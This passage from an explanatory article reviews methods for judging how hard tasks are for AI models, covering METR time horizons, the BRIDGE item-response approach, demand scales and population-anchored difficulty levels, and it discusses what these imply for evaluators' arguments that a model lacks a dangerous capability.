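In that range, human time would have given almost no basis for ruling out a capability. A model that failed a 3-minute task could easily have passed a 25-minute one. Today's best models are well past half an hour, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the line to stay straight for tasks longer than METR's current ones, and a chart drawn with METR's formula would not reveal another flat stretch.

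### Tasks on which models do unexpectedly well or badly

A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks is much more consistent on each task than a coin toss would be. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

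Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern in all the data. For 83% of model-task pairs, every attempt had the same result, compared with about 60% if the time a task takes humans were all that mattered. Something else about the task usually decides the outcome. Part of it is messiness, and part seems to be the kind of work, because a model tends to do unusually well or badly on whole families of related tasks.

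A model with a two-hour horizon can reliably do some tasks that take people far longer, and an evaluator can learn more about a particular danger from the list of tasks the model always passes than from its horizon. Repeating a failed task a few more times is unlikely to change the result, but changing the tools or the prompt might.

### Working backwards from models' results

Timing people is slow and expensive, so *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates human completion times without new human testers. It collects the passes and failures of many models on several benchmarks, including METR's tasks, repairs to real software and the Cybench hacking puzzles, with results for about half of the possible pairs of model and task. It then uses item response theory to give each task a difficulty, b, based entirely on which models passed it.

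On its own, b has no units. Liu and colleagues gave it some by comparing it with the known human times h of METR's tasks, and found that a straight line fits well:

log h = slope × b + intercept

Each extra unit of b corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time. If a task with b = 0 takes a person ten minutes, one with b = 3 takes 10 × 2.26³, or almost two hours. The line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Liu and colleagues could then use it to estimate a human time for any task on another benchmark from the models' results alone. They also found that horizons were doubling about every six months, close to Kwa and colleagues' figure. The check is only partly independent, because the scale comes from METR's human times.

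The overall fit can be good even with Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch. METR's tasks range from single actions on a computer to projects that take many hours, and a line can fit well across that wide a range while being nearly useless between 2 and 30 minutes.

BRIDGE has a weakness that mirrors human projection, because it treats AI failure as evidence that a task takes people a long time. If most models failed to count the steaming mugs in a picture, BRIDGE would estimate that counting them takes a person hours. It doesn't use the content of the task, so it can't detect that the estimate is absurd. The method is reliable only for tasks similar to those used to set its scale.

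It also cannot rate a task that every model fails, because the results look the same whether the task is slightly too hard for the best model or hopeless for all of them. For this reason, Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench puzzles that no model had solved. Evaluators often worry most about tasks that no model has done yet.

### Asking a model how hard a task is

A simpler method is to ask a model how many minutes an expert would need for a task. Liu and colleagues did this for comparison, giving GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each task's description and some examples of known length. Unlike BRIDGE, this method could correctly rate counting mugs as quick.

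The *SciPredict* results suggest, though, that a model's difficulty estimates are less useful than a person's. Averaging estimates from several models may not help much, because models' estimates agree with one another more than with people's and may share the same mistake.

### Scales of task demands

Human time and BRIDGE's b both reduce difficulty to one number, which cannot show why a task is hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 numbers instead. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five are for areas of knowledge. The last two, volume and atypicality, are for things that make a task harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. Volume is the amount of work in a task, such as an exercise with ten simple sums that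 must all be right. Atypicality is how unusual the task is, which matters because a model may have memorized a common one.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A written guide describes each level and gives three example questions for it. In one example, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question might score 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A logic puzzle about which A's are B's might score 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding minds.

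A language model used the guides, which people had written, to score 16,108 questions on all 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues compared its scores with people's to check that it had applied the guides correctly. They then ran 15 language models on the questions and worked out each one's ability on each scale. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low.

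This is more informative than a ranking. A second task, H, might have demands of 1, 1, 4 and 2. H's demands total 8, compared with 5 for that question (E), and most people would probably call H harder. But the model has enough of every ability H requires, so it should pass H despite failing E. On this account, failing E rules out passing H only if H demands at least as much as E on the scale that caused the failure. An evaluator who doesn't know which scale that was can rule out a pass only if H demands at least as much as E on all 18 scales. Few pairs of tasks from different fields would meet that condition.

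Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict each model's results on new questions, using the demand scores and the model's past successes and failures. It did better than two standard methods that learn directly from the text of the questions. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data, which is the situation evaluators are usually in. The test covered only language models from early 2025 or earlier, so it does not show how well the method works for agents that carry out an attack over several hours.

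The scales also depend on people because Zhou and colleagues took most of them from research on human and animal minds, after dropping some that seemed unhelpful for AI, such as processing speed. If models fail for a reason that psychologists never had to name, the scales may miss it. For example, counting the r's in a made-up word would presumably score near zero for reasoning and knowledge, but tokenization makes it hard for a model. The atypicality scale might catch some of these cases, and should at least separate a cipher with a shift of 2 from one with a shift of 13.

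### Tying the scales to the world's population

A level of 3 for logical reasoning and a level of 3 for knowledge of history are not necessarily equally hard for people. Romero and colleagues try to make them comparable by defining each level by the share of the world's population who could answer correctly:

level = −log_B(share who succeed)

With B = 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a thousand could answer is at level 3. The choice of B makes a large difference. If B were 5, the second question would be at about level 4.3.

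Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues started from published results for five sets of questions, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. They gave a language model each question, a description of the test-takers and the share who answered correctly. The model then estimated what share of all people would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, language and how much adults forget after leaving school.

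To check these estimates, they had the model use one group of test-takers' results to predict the results of everyone who took the same test. The best versions of the method had low errors, and the order of difficulty was mostly preserved. This supports extrapolating from some 15-year-olds to others, but it is weaker evidence for extrapolating from schoolchildren to retired farmers, for whom there were no results to compare.

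After this adjustment, current models compared better with people on knowledge than on other abilities. An assessor impressed by how much a model knows should therefore expect its other abilities to be less impressive. A person's knowledge is often a reasonable sign of their other abilities, since someone who knows a lot of chemistry has usually learned to reason about it too.

### Why the link is strong in some fields and weak in others

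Measurements of how closely human and model difficulty go together vary enormously.

| Tasks | Measure of human difficulty | Variation shared with model difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (ChatGPT 3.5) | Share of people who fail | 0.2% |
| Spelling puzzles | How hard people find them | 8–18% |
| METR's tasks (BRIDGE) | Expert time, on a log scale | 81% |

The figures for spelling puzzles are the squares of the measured correlations, which run from 0.28 to 0.42. Nguyen and Fithian also cite two weaker cases. METR found little connection between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and another group found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of labor market tasks.

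Some of this variation comes from how researchers measure. The first figure describes one model's answers, which depend partly on luck, while BRIDGE averages out much of the luck by pooling many models. The range of tasks matters even more. Suppose human time accounts for 81% of the variation when tasks run from seconds to many hours. If a test had only a fifth of that spread and nothing else changed, human time would account for about 15%, a correlation of 0.38. That is within the range for spelling puzzles, so a weak correlation on a narrow test does not necessarily mean that different things are hard for people and models.

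The strong correlation on METR's tasks largely reflects comparisons between very short and very long ones, such as a one-minute task and a ten-hour project, so it gives much less support to a rule-out argument that compares a two-hour test with a four-hour attack.

The cause of difficulty better explains the result for school mathematics. A narrow range of difficulty cannot explain it, because the problems ran from very easy to very hard. A long software task takes a person many steps, each of which can go wrong. A model has to get through many of the same steps, so both are more likely to fail as the task grows. But people may find a school problem hard because they have forgotten the method, which doesn't make it hard for a model trained on thousands of textbooks.

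For video questions, time may measure the wrong thing. A person who needs 40 minutes to answer a question about a film may have spent 39 of them watching it. METR avoids this problem in its own tasks by not counting repetition as length, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. For labor-market tasks, a likely cause is variety, since an hour of drafting a contract and an hour of planning a shift rota are hard for different reasons.

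Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing every set of horizons with a plot of each task's human time against its difficulty for AI, so that readers can see where the link is weak. An evaluator could make the same plot before using human time in a safety argument. A task too dangerous to run will be missing from the plot, so the evaluator will have to judge which plotted tasks it most resembles.
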